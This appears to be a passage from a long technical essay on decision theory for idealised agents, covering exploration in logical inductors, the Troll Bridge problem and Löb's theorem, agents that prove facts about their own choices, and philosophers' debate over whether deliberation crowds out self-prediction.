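A program that always took the five would soon become predictable and receive about 105 dollars per round. The exploring agent receives much less. When ε is 0.01, its payoffs depend on its habits as follows.

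| Bill the agent usually takes | P(A=5) | Payoff for taking the five | Payoff for taking the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The agent finds that taking the ten pays 5 dollars more, whatever it usually does, so it learns to take the ten. The inductor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with about 11 dollars per round when it could have had 104.

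The inductor can't predict on which rounds the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whether the agent explores or not. An agent that usually takes the five and explores by taking the ten still collects the reward for being predicted to take the five. By exploring, the agent therefore learns only how the two bills compare under a fixed prediction. It doesn't learn how its payoff would differ if the inductor predicted the ten instead of the five, although that difference is far larger than the difference between the bills.

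A defender of CDT would say that the agent has learned correctly, since the prediction is already settled when the agent chooses. What it learned is also consistent with EDT once it can read the prediction, because its choice then gives it no further evidence about the prediction. Still, anyone who could choose the agent's program in advance would choose one that takes the five.

The outcome depends on the predictor being no better informed than the agent. A much stronger predictor could also foresee the agent's exploratory actions. The agent would then get 105 dollars when it explored by taking the five and only 10 when it explored by taking the ten, so it would learn to take the five.

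A similar problem arises in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to copy it. If they begin by cooperating, the opponent doesn't anticipate the agent's occasional random defections and keeps cooperating, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent therefore learns to defect more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent never connects the change with its own behaviour.

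Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result for reinforcement learning agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards. In problems like Newcomb's, such an agent can settle on a policy only if the policy is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it chooses is best given that the agent has that policy. Always taking the five isn't ratifiable in Garrabrant's problem, because an agent known to have that policy would get 5 dollars more by taking the ten.

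### Exploring less and less often

One way to limit the harm from exploration is to explore less over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, begins with two competing requirements. The agent must explore enough in total to bankrupt any trader that keeps betting against good actions, but its probability of exploring must approach zero so that its choices become the best ones in the limit.

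If the agent explores on round n with probability 1/2^n, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the agent will explore only a few times ever, and a rich enough trader can survive its losses. If the probability is 1/n instead, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, although slowly. Over 10,000 rounds of the five-and-ten problem, the agent would then take the five for exploration about ten times. This costs about 49 dollars, compared with 500 when ε is fixed at 0.01.

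A trader can get around this by betting only on selected rounds, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores on those rounds with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. It may then choose badly on these rounds forever, and although they are a vanishing fraction of the total, they might be the ones that matter most.

The post's solution protects every series of rounds that an efficient trader could pick out. Let X be such a series, and give each X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. The agent explores with a probability of at least p(X)/k on the kth round in X. To do this, it sets its probability of exploring on round n to

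Σ p(X) × X_n

where X_n is 1/k if round n is the kth round in X, and zero if round n is not in X. Along any X, the exploration adds up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit, so a trader that attacks on every round in X goes bankrupt. On any single round, the total still approaches zero as n increases.

If an agent draws its randomness from its own probabilities, one must also show that it explores infinitely often. The natural argument is that if it stopped, a trader could make unlimited money by selling shares in the claim that it will explore. *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* finds a gap in this argument when the agent learns only much later whether it explored. The trader might build up unlimited debts in the meantime, but if it waits for results before trading again, it trades so seldom that its profits stay limited. The objection was later withdrawn as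 not very relevant. It is enough to assume that results arrive in good time on some suitable series of rounds.

Permanent harm remains a problem, as *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges. The agent must never take an action that destroys all value for ever, but the method requires it to take every action infinitely often. Exploring less often doesn't help with Garrabrant's second problem either. The inductor still doesn't predict the rare exploratory choices, so they still favour the ten.

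### Exploring predictably

Demski's post *Predictable Exploration* points out that ordinary exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, whereas in Newcomb's problem and many games it needs to know what happens when others expect the action. Demski therefore considers an agent that explores on an easily predicted schedule. In Garrabrant's second problem, taking the five on schedule would pay about 105 dollars and taking the ten on schedule about 10, which is the comparison the agent needs.

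But if the agent's own inductor can predict the exploration schedule, it can predict which action the agent will take on each round. It then assigns the other actions probabilities near zero, so their conditional expectations become unreliable or undefined, which is the problem exploration was meant to solve.

Demski's answer is to let the agent decide using an earlier state of the market. This market hasn't run long enough to predict the exploration, so it gives every action a reasonable probability. Other agents that have computed for longer can predict the exploration and respond to it. The drawback is that the agent acts on less refined beliefs. It can't switch to the later market's beliefs before comparing the actions, because the later market can already predict which action the agent will take.

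A predictable agent can also be exploited. If an agent predictably cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, its opponent has no reason to cooperate and would probably learn to defect. Demski proposes exploring whole policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the opponent. An opponent that understands this does best by cooperating. The agent then learns that NicerBot works well, and adopts the policy even when it isn't exploring.

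When the two ideas are combined, an early market chooses a policy that responds to a later market's predictions. Demski describes several gaps in the plan. Simple agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway, and a shrewd opponent might also defect to hold out for an even more generous policy. The early market must be developed enough to choose a sensible policy, but no one has said how to recognize when it is. There are also far too many possible policies for the market to consider, so someone has to find a small set that is still useful.

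In matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's move, an agent should be as hard to predict as possible. But a commenter on Demski's post observes that the chicken rule and exploration make an agent unpredictable in every situation, even to a partner who would have cooperated after foreseeing its move. The commenter would prefer an agent that chooses when to be predictable. To choose well, the agent would need to know what happens when it acts predictably, and neither the chicken rule nor exploration gives it a way to find out.

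## Troll Bridge: a problem in which agents with the rule refuse a good option

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which an agent with the chicken rule refuses a good option, even though the rule keeps every action open as intended. Demski described the problem in 2019 in *Troll Bridge*, using a story that probably came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

An agent wants to cross a river by a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an error in its logic. The agent can also wade across the river, which is a safe but worse route. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The agent knows all this and its own source code.

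Which reasons count as bad depends on how the agent works. A reason is bad if it would make the agent cross without having judged that crossing is good. An agent with the chicken rule crosses for a bad reason if the rule makes it cross.

### An agent that needs proof

Modal UDT looks for proofs of the highest payoff first. If it reasons in Peano arithmetic and checks crossing before staying, it would cross for a bad reason only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

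Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic proves B as follows.

1. Suppose that B is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can easily prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. Either result conflicts with B, so it is provable that the agent does not cross.
4. It is then also provable that crossing yields 10, because a false assumption implies everything. The agent responds to such a proof by crossing. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it proves that the agent crosses as well as that it doesn't, and is inconsistent.
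5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

Step 4 relies on the implicit chicken rule. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields anything better than −10, so it stays.

Demski's post introduces the two suppositions in the opposite order. A reader objected that one can't in general apply Löb's theorem to something proved only under an assumption. The proof here discharges both suppositions before applying Löb's theorem, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

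Demski criticizes B rather than the decision to stay. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But one would expect such an agent to be unsure what would happen on the bridge, and this one is certain of disaster. It also seems to reason as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

### The conjecture about short proofs

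Eisenstat originally aimed the problem at a proposal for telling an action's real consequences from spurious ones. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ would be true if φ were. The idea suits agents with the chicken rule because, for them, a spurious proof that first refutes the action has to be long. Demski describes such proof-length counterfactuals as essentially a generalization of the chicken rule.

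*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains the same problem without the troll. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. "If the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing" has a short proof, while "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" has none. If the agent's search is limited to proofs of length n, both statements have proofs, and their lengths can be compared. The length of the first proof grows only with the logarithm of n. The second statement can now be proved in Peano arithmetic by running the agent to the end and finding that it takes action 2. But every proof of the second statement is too long for the agent's search, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one by taking action 1.

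The post traces the error to the inference in step 2 above: if the agent takes action 1, its search for a proof must have succeeded. This reasons from effect to cause, since the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, but CDT doesn't allow it. CDT cuts the arrows leading into the action, so the action no longer carries information about what produced it. Nobody had a good equivalent of cutting arrows for logical statements.

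A revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* also failed because of a counterexample from Eisenstat. *Counterfactual Induction* still builds on the idea, describing a variant of logical induction that uses proof lengths to determine what happens in impossible worlds.

### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks its logic is very probably sound, one would expect it to take the small risk and cross. Demski gives such an agent the following program.

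1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, cross if E[U | cross] is greater than E[U | stay], and stay if it isn't.

The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of clause 1. As before, T is the agent's theory, and P respects logic, so it gives probability zero to everything T refutes. T can prove this about P. Let B again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The first five steps below take place inside T.

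1. Suppose that T proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its program, either P(cross) = 0, or both actions have positive probability and E[U | cross] is greater than E[U | stay].
3. In the latter case, T refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10", so this sentence has probability zero. All of P(cross) falls on cases in which the payoff is −10, and E[U | cross] = −10 × P(cross) / P(cross) = −10.
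4. T proves that staying yields 0, so E[U | stay] = 0. This is more than −10, so the agent would have stayed. That leaves only P(cross) = 0.
5. The agent therefore crosses because of clause 1, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So if T proves B, B is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves B.

The calculation in step 3 now applies to the agent's actual probabilities. If T is sound and P gives zero only to sentences that T refutes, the chicken rule guarantees that P(cross) is positive, so E[U | cross] exists and equals −10. This is less than E[U | stay], which equals 0, so the agent stays.

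Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.001 to crossing because of clause 1. It is certain that it would not cross for any other reason, so P(cross) is also 0.001, and the value of crossing is −10 × 0.001 / 0.001 = −10. The probability cancels, however small it is. By contrast, someone who planned to cross and saw a 0.001 risk that the bridge would blow up would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

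| Probability of crossing because of clause 1 | Payoff if the bridge blows up | Value of crossing to someone who weighs the risk | E[U \| cross] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | 8 | −10 |
| 0.001 | −10 | 9.98 | −10 |
| 0.001 | −0.000001 | about 9.99 | −0.000001 |

In the last row, the agent gives up a payoff of 10 to avoid losing a millionth. The derivation still works because step 4 requires only that being blown up is worse than staying.

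The chicken rule works as intended here, since both actions have positive probability and so both expectations are defined. The forged ten-dollar bill also had a defined but misleading value, which a different division of probability would have corrected. In Troll Bridge, every P that meets the assumptions gives −10.

The danger the agent avoids is also not real, because a sound theory never triggers clause 1. The agent assigns probability to crossing only in nonstandard models where P(cross) = 0, as in Fallenstein's problem with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. A one-line program that always crosses does not have clause 1 and gets 10.

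### Ties and default actions

Demski's agent stays if the two expected utilities are equal. If it crossed in that case, Demski would have the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well, and the same proof would work. Changing the troll seems unnecessary with these payoffs because, assuming B is provable, the agent compares −10 with 0, so no tie can occur.

A reader suspected that the result for the agent that needs proof depended on the last line of its program, which tells it to stay if it finds no proof. If that line told it to cross, the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and step 2 would fail. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's sanity depended on its default action, since nobody could know in advance which default to choose. One can also have the troll blow up the bridge whenever the agent uses its default. The agent would then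 no longer reason as if it controlled arithmetic, but it would still reject crossing because of a circular argument about its own faults.

The same reader proposed a more general agent that runs through every possible payoff for every action, and thought it would escape the problem. This agent always finds the proof that staying yields 0, so its default never matters. Demski repeated the derivation for this agent and found that the derivation still worked, and the reader agreed.

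### Agents with limited time

The P in the derivation assigns zero to everything that T refutes, which no real program could do. According to Demski, the agent only has to respect the proofs it has found and eventually find the proof of B. One reader thought that an agent unsure of its own consistency would cross because the expected utility was positive. It might at first, but once it finds the proof, it too becomes certain of B, and being unsure of its consistency no longer helps.

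The reader then raised a better objection, about the meaning of "provable" in step 1. If it means provable in Peano arithmetic, an agent with limited time may cross because it hasn't found the proof yet, so step 4 fails. If it means that the agent's own search finds a proof, only finitely many statements are provable, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski referred the reader to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for searches of limited length, and conceded that it needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may miss the required proof.

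Another reader said they would avoid the problem by telling themselves they were generally reasonable, expecting to be fine, and thinking no further. Demski replied that EDT has no provision for stopping halfway through a calculation. An agent that could stop would have to do so very early, because the proof of B is only a few lines long, and an agent's early beliefs are usually poor. If it wrongly decided that a line of thought was harmful, it would have no way to discover the mistake.

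### Exploration and logical inductors

Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. If the troll ignored exploration, the agent could cross on an exploratory round and get 10, so B would not follow. Demski therefore has the troll blow up the bridge on those rounds too. The justification is that exploring closely resembles the chicken rule, and that an agent crossing at random isn't doing so because it's a good idea.

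The derivation then works again. If B is provable for a given round, the agent's expected utilities don't lead it to cross on that round. If it crosses, it is either exploring or following the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up in both cases. Exploration is supposed to correct false beliefs about actions the agent avoids. Here it confirms the belief that crossing blows up the bridge, because the agent crosses only on exploratory rounds and the bridge blows up every time. If the agent explores on 1 per cent of rounds, it crosses on 0.5 per cent of all rounds and loses an average of 0.05 per round.

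A logical inductor might cross for a long time, get 10 nearly every time, and seem to have learned that the bridge is safe. Then, according to Demski, it finds the proof of B and stops crossing.

Demski's post omits the proof of this last claim, which is less secure than the others. A commenter under Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) had doubted the argument for inductors and suggested a test case in which a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth is determined to cross. Demski thought the trader would be ruined at once if the market became certain of every theorem as soon as someone proved it. If the market only approached certainty quickly, Demski expected much the same result but could see how the difference might block the proof. According to a comment under *Musings on Exploration*, Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "provable" with "has a probability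 of at least 0.95". Agents that are merely confident may therefore not be trapped as agents with proofs are.

### Learners that don't reason about proofs

A troll can also trouble an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose it blows up the bridge whenever the learner explores. A learner that starts with a low estimate of crossing will cross only when exploring, so it always gets blown up and its estimate stays low. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem. A learner that starts with a high estimate crosses without exploring and gets 10, which reinforces the estimate. The learner's outcome therefore depends on its initial estimate, whereas the agent that reasons about proofs refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are.

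In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski sets two tests for a real Troll Bridge. Crossing must be impossible for the agent whatever it believes at the start, and there must still be a sense that it could just cross and be fine. Suppose the troll also punishes any crossing that lacks a record of successful crossings. No learner can then succeed, because the first successful crossing would already require a record. This version passes the first test but fails the second. A learner that gives up on this bridge is no more mistaken than a person who stops putting a hand in the fire after being burned every time.

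### Conditioning on an action as if it were news

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and an inclination to smoke. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT appears to recommend against it, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion.

| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
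| Hidden fault | a lesion | an inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | smoke | cross |
| Harm that comes with the fault | cancer | the troll blows up the bridge |

In both Troll Bridge and the Smoking Lesion, the agent avoids a harmless action because the action would be bad news about the agent. Demski was never satisfied with how philosophers set up the Smoking Lesion, and came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The Smoking Lesion story gives the link between smoking and cancer as a medical fact. Troll Bridge is worse for EDT, since crossing is a sign of faulty logic only because an agent of this kind with sound logic refuses to cross.

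On this reading, the fault lies in conditioning, and the chicken rule only exposes it. EDT evaluates an action by adding "I do this" to what the agent knows and seeing what follows, as if the agent had observed itself acting. The agent that searches for proofs does the same by adding "I do this" to its axioms. If an agent is already certain that crossing implies −10, then adding "I cross" yields −10, however strong the evidence that the bridge is sturdy. Demski concludes in a 2021 post that almost any theory that works this way will fail at the bridge.

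The post also considers an agent whose probabilities follow logic only loosely, so that a proof of B would not force it to value crossing at −10. This can block the derivation, but it looks like an arbitrary exception. Such an agent loses money to anyone who bets against it on sentences it could have proved or disproved. Correcting this would normally be an improvement, but here it would stop the agent from crossing. The alternative is to evaluate actions by something other than conditional expectation, which leaves an agent freer to disagree with its own proofs about actions it doesn't take.

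### Whether the agent is reasoning badly

The first reader to comment on Demski's post found nothing wrong with the agent that needs proof. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent should not cross. Another defender pointed out that B is true. Anyone who saw an agent with this code step onto the bridge should infer that its logic had failed. An agent that refused to act until it was certain of its own consistency would never act, and this would not be a mistake, because such certainty doesn't exist.

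A third commenter accepted that an observer should believe B, but thought the agent should not use it when deciding. In the commenter's view, the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't cause a flaw in arithmetic. Demski agreed, and said that how much the problem counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

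The discussion then turned to chess. Suppose a player sees that moving the queen into danger leads to checkmate in four moves. The player also knows that players who endanger their queens are mostly poor ones, and that a poor player would bungle the following moves. If the player rejects the move because making it would show them to be poor, the player has reasoned badly. Demski argued that a player must work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is foolish.

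The first reader was not convinced, arguing that a player whose skill varies from day to day has reason to be careful with moves that look especially attractive on bad days and turn out especially badly then. Demski conceded this and agreed that expecting to play badly after a foolish-looking move can be sensible, but not if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it, and the player expects to play badly only because the move is foolish.

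Demski was willing to accept that the reasoning of the agent that needs proof might be of the sensible kind, because that agent has an independent reason to stay. It takes no risks, and it cannot know that the bridge is safe. The agent that uses probabilities lacks that reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk. Before it found the proof, it had no reason to think that crossing was foolish, let alone to be certain of it. I think this is the decisive difference between the two versions.

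### Whether the problem is unfair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge shouldn't count against agents that explore, because one can build a similar trap for almost any learner. A troll could punish learners that overestimate the value of untried actions, learners that add a bonus for what an action might teach them, or even a human who thinks "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". Randomized trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and a troll that punishes them keeps the agent from using them to learn that the bridge is safe.

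The post names one possible exception, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This method has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. A commenter replied that the method still randomizes, and the original poster agreed that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

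This is a good defence of learners that explore, since the troll does blow them up. It is a weaker defence of the agent with only the chicken rule. If that agent's theory is sound, the rule never makes it cross, so the troll never punishes it. Troll Bridge also differs from the "evil" problems, which penalize an agent for whatever it chooses. Here the agent gets 0 because of what it believes about crossing, which it never does.

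Whether Troll Bridge is a fair criticism of a decision theory also depends on what the troll counts as a bad reason. A reader proposed that an agent crosses for a bad reason whenever it has a proof that crossing turns out badly, and argued that practically every agent would then fail. Demski answered that this definition assumes that agents should evaluate actions by proof, which is the point in dispute. For the criticism to be fair, the theory's own supporters should agree that the reason is bad. People who think that agents should act on proofs would agree that acting on an inconsistent logic is a bad reason.

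### What happens without the rule

Dropping the chicken rule doesn't get the agent across, even though every version of Troll Bridge that Demski discusses relies on some form of the rule. Suppose that clause 1 instead tells the agent to stay if P(cross) = 0, as in the agent that skips actions without a value. The agent would then stay if it found a proof that it doesn't cross. By Benson-Tilsen's general argument, it therefore never crosses, whatever the payoffs, even on an ordinary bridge with a fortune on the other side.

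Demski calls the situation a "catch-22". Agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule makes another harmful proof possible. Dropping the rule would make things worse, since spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. An agent without the rule would need another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of what would follow from actions it doesn't take. Demski warns that some candidates, including proof-length counterfactuals, fail on variants of Troll Bridge.

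One could also accept that the problem is too hard and that agents will sometimes fail this way. Demski doesn't expect to meet many trolls, and treats the example as a simple test of theories whose behaviour in complicated situations is difficult to work out.

A comment under *Musings on Exploration* suggests a compromise, in which the agent generally uses the chicken rule but can decide not to in cases like Troll Bridge. But the agent would need the rule to reason about the consequences of switching it off. The comment compares this decision to Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. In that problem, whether the Predictor fills a box depends on what the participant would do on seeing it full. Similarly, how well the agent can reason when it sees no proof of its own action depends on what it would do if it saw one.

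## What the agent may know about its own choice

An agent with the chicken rule cannot prove in its own logic what it will do. The rule depends on this, but it is an odd property to want in an agent, since self-knowledge usually helps with decisions. In 2012 Nesov worked out how much such an agent has to leave unknown, and for how long.

### Contradicting a prediction within a set time

Nesov began with predictors in general, noting that an agent that can simulate a predictor can do the opposite of the prediction, as in the halting proof. A predictor that announces only what it has validly proved avoids being wrong about this agent, because it never proves anything about the agent's action and so makes no prediction.

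The chicken rule applies the same method to the agent's own reasoning. Without an oracle, the agent can't check every prediction that its logic implies, but it only has to avoid predicting its action until it has decided. For Newcomb's problem, Nesov's "finite" diagonal step works like this:

1. The designer finds the ordinary proofs that one-boxing yields a million and that two-boxing yields a thousand. These use only the code of the world program. Let L be the length of the longer one.
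2. The designer chooses a number of steps, M, that is enough to search all proofs up to slightly more than twice L.
3. Before deciding, the agent searches for M steps for a proof about its own action. If it finds one, it contradicts it.
4. Otherwise, it gives each action the first value it can prove and takes the better one.

Step 3 protects the agent in the same way as the margin does in Slepnev's version with a self-adjusting limit. A short spurious proof about one-boxing, combined with the ordinary proof, would refute one-boxing within M steps, so a sound logic has no such spurious proof. Unlike Slepnev's version, however, this one requires the designer to know L in advance.

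The method blocks only short, unconditional predictions. A full trace of the program still proves which action the agent takes, and conditional predictions are still possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" and "if I defect, the other player defects". Neither proof requires it to know that it will cooperate. Nesov notes that if the players hid these connections as well, both would suffer, because they would find it harder to cooperate when neither could tell how the other would respond.

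### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Nesov also tried the method on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. The contents then look the same whichever action it considers, so it takes both boxes for the extra thousand dollars. The predictor has to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent misses out on a million dollars because of its greater computing power.

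Nesov argues that an agent needs more than one possible outcome to compare, just as it needs more than one possible action. He therefore has the agent keep itself from predicting the predictor's decision. The predictor uses its limited power to look for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the box only if it finds such a proof. The agent searches for M steps, and if it learns that the predictor has predicted one-boxing, it takes both boxes. That would contradict the predictor's proof, so if the logic is sound, the agent never learns of the prediction within M steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the box is full.

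A reader raised a difficulty that also puzzled Slepnev. If the predictor does fill the box, running it to the end proves this, and a powerful agent will find that proof. Nesov answered that the agent decides before its search gets that far. M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and deciding early may also make the agent simple enough for the predictor to reason about.

In this sketch of a solution, M has to be large enough for the agent to find the conditional statement, but small enough for a weak predictor to reason about the agent's search. Nesov was interested in whether an agent could keep an event unpredictable but still conditionally predictable.

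### Sabotage and self-modification

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He also proves that simple agents can't guarantee the best result without the rule, which partly answers this objection. He suggests that such sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that this is a reason to study agents that don't. An agent that is unsure what its program will output might be able to reason coherently about other outputs.

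The chicken rule also limits the agent's self-knowledge less than the word "sabotage" suggests. The agent can still read its source code and prove what would follow from each action, and someone reasoning in a stronger theory can prove which action it takes.

Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether the agent would delete the clause if it could rewrite itself. The answer depends on what the agent can prove about its successor. Suppose the agent first decides whether to keep the clause, and its successor then faces the five-and-ten problem with the bad search order from the five-and-ten derivation. The successor takes the ten if it has the clause and the five if it doesn't. If the first agent reasons in ZFC and its successor in Peano arithmetic, the first agent can prove both facts, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, and so it keeps the clause.

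An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't argue this way. To prove that its successor takes the ten, it would have to prove that the successor never plays chicken, and Peano arithmetic can't prove this. The agent might still keep the clause, but it would need another reason. So the commenter who thought an agent would recognise the purpose of its chicken rule was assuming that the agent could trust its own logic more than it can prove is justified.

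### Two agents with different lists

*A problem with "playing chicken with the universe" as an approach to UDT*, a March 2013 post that links to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, raises an objection about two agents that both follow the rule. Slepnev's agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy. Suppose instead that the players differ only in how they look for refuted actions, with the first player checking cooperation first and the second checking defection first. Neither ever finds a refutation in the real world, so one would expect the difference not to matter.

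The order in which the players list their actions matters, because Peano arithmetic can prove only what holds in all its models, including those in which it is inconsistent. In such a model every statement counts as provable, so each player takes the first action on its list. If the first player's list starts with cooperation and the second's starts with defection, the first cooperates and the second defects. Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove "if the first player cooperates, so does the second".

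Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. The outcome depends on what the model contains.

| What holds in the model | First player | Second player | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic is inconsistent | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| It is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent | defects | cooperates | 3 |
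| It doesn't prove that it is inconsistent, but proves that it does prove this | defects | defects | 1 |
| None of these, as in the real world | gives up | gives up | – |

In the second row, each player has refuted the second action on its list and takes that action. In the third row, neither player has refuted either action. The first player knows only the two outcomes above, so it values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 3, and defects. The second player reasons the same way.

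In the real world, the first player can prove that cooperating yields 0, because it cooperates only in models of the first kind. Defecting yields 3 in some models and 1 in others, so it has no provable value, and Slepnev's algorithm gives up. If both players had used the same list, they would have cooperated in the first row and defected in the second. Each could then have proved that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and both would have cooperated.

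Readers tried to repair the algorithm. One suggested removing the chicken step and choosing the action with the highest provable *minimum* utility, returning an error if there is no highest. This fails because of Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent returns an error, it would also prove every minimum for every action, so there would be no highest minimum and the agent would return an error. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent returns an error.

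The same reader then proposed going through all theorems in order and taking the first action that a theorem refutes. This works if Peano arithmetic can prove that both players would first reach a refutation of the same action. But if the players go through the theorems in different orders, there may again be a model in which they act differently. The reply was that no such change removes the underlying problem, because there is always a model in which everything is provable, and what the agent does in that model limits what it can prove. Designers could agree on a standard order, but that would not help an agent that meets one built by someone outside the agreement.

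### Facts that give the choice away

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, a later post, argues that the rule doesn't protect an agent that proves something only about a correlate of its choice. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. It will in fact take the five. One might prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving anything about what it will take. One could also prove that if it takes the ten, it pictures a 10. Assuming it takes the ten, then, it pictures both numbers, which is a contradiction, and any value for the ten follows.

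The second case replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. One can use the scans and the details of how the predictor works to prove that it will predict "five". If the agent takes the ten, the predictor will also have predicted "ten", so it has made two incompatible predictions.

The rule in its original form blocks both cases. If assuming that the agent takes the ten leads to a contradiction, then the same logic proves that it doesn't take the ten. The oracle reports that this proof exists, so the agent takes the ten. A sound logic therefore can't prove both that this agent pictures a 5 and that its picture always matches its choice. An agent that searches for a limited time is more vulnerable, because it might find the false value before it finds the proof that it doesn't take the ten. But once it has derived the contradiction, that proof needs only a few more lines, which Nesov's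 or Slepnev's safety margin would cover.

The objection is stronger when someone other than the agent does the reasoning. The post describes what "we" could prove from the scans, and an outside observer can't falsify a proof about the agent by acting differently. But the observer still can't say what would have happened if the agent had taken the ten. The post calls the rule a "hack" because it avoids one contradiction without specifying how to construct counterfactuals.

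A commenter suggested imagining two possible worlds, one in which the agent pictures and takes the five and another in which it pictures and takes the ten. This is the natural answer, but it changes the agent's picture along with its choice, and according to the post, nobody has given a general rule for what to change.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people can predict their own choices while making them. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any option a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that they give their options no probabilities at all. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

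Spohn argues that betting prices cannot measure the probability a person gives to their own choice. If someone thinks an ordinary event has a probability of 0.45, a fair price for a bet that pays 200 dollars if it happens is 90 dollars. But suppose someone can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and is offered bets on taking the five. A bet that costs 90 dollars and pays 100 is worth accepting, because buying it and taking the five brings in 15 dollars altogether. A bet that costs 1 dollar and pays 4 is not worth accepting, because taking the five would then bring in only 8 dollars, less than the ten-dollar bill. The person pays 90 cents per dollar of prize in the first case and refuses to pay 25 cents in the second, because only the net gain matters.

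*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives a different argument. Suppose someone prefers a to b and can bet on choosing a. They can guarantee a win by choosing a, so they should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If a fair price measures probability, they must be certain that they will choose a. But Levi thinks that an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so b is no longer an option. The only options left are those that a theory of rational choice would recommend, so the theory cannot rule anything out. To avoid this, he denies that people should assign probabilities to their own options. They could keep the probabilities and never use them to calculate expected values, but then the probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon".

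Rabinowicz objected that someone might be willing to buy the bet *and* choose a, but not to buy the bet on its own. A person who doubted that they would go through with a would be wary of paying as much as the prize for a bet that could at best break even. Levi replied that such doubts don't arise for a person who controls both the bet and the choice. In his view, a person who has to consider the bet on its own isn't deliberating, and may then have any probabilities they like.

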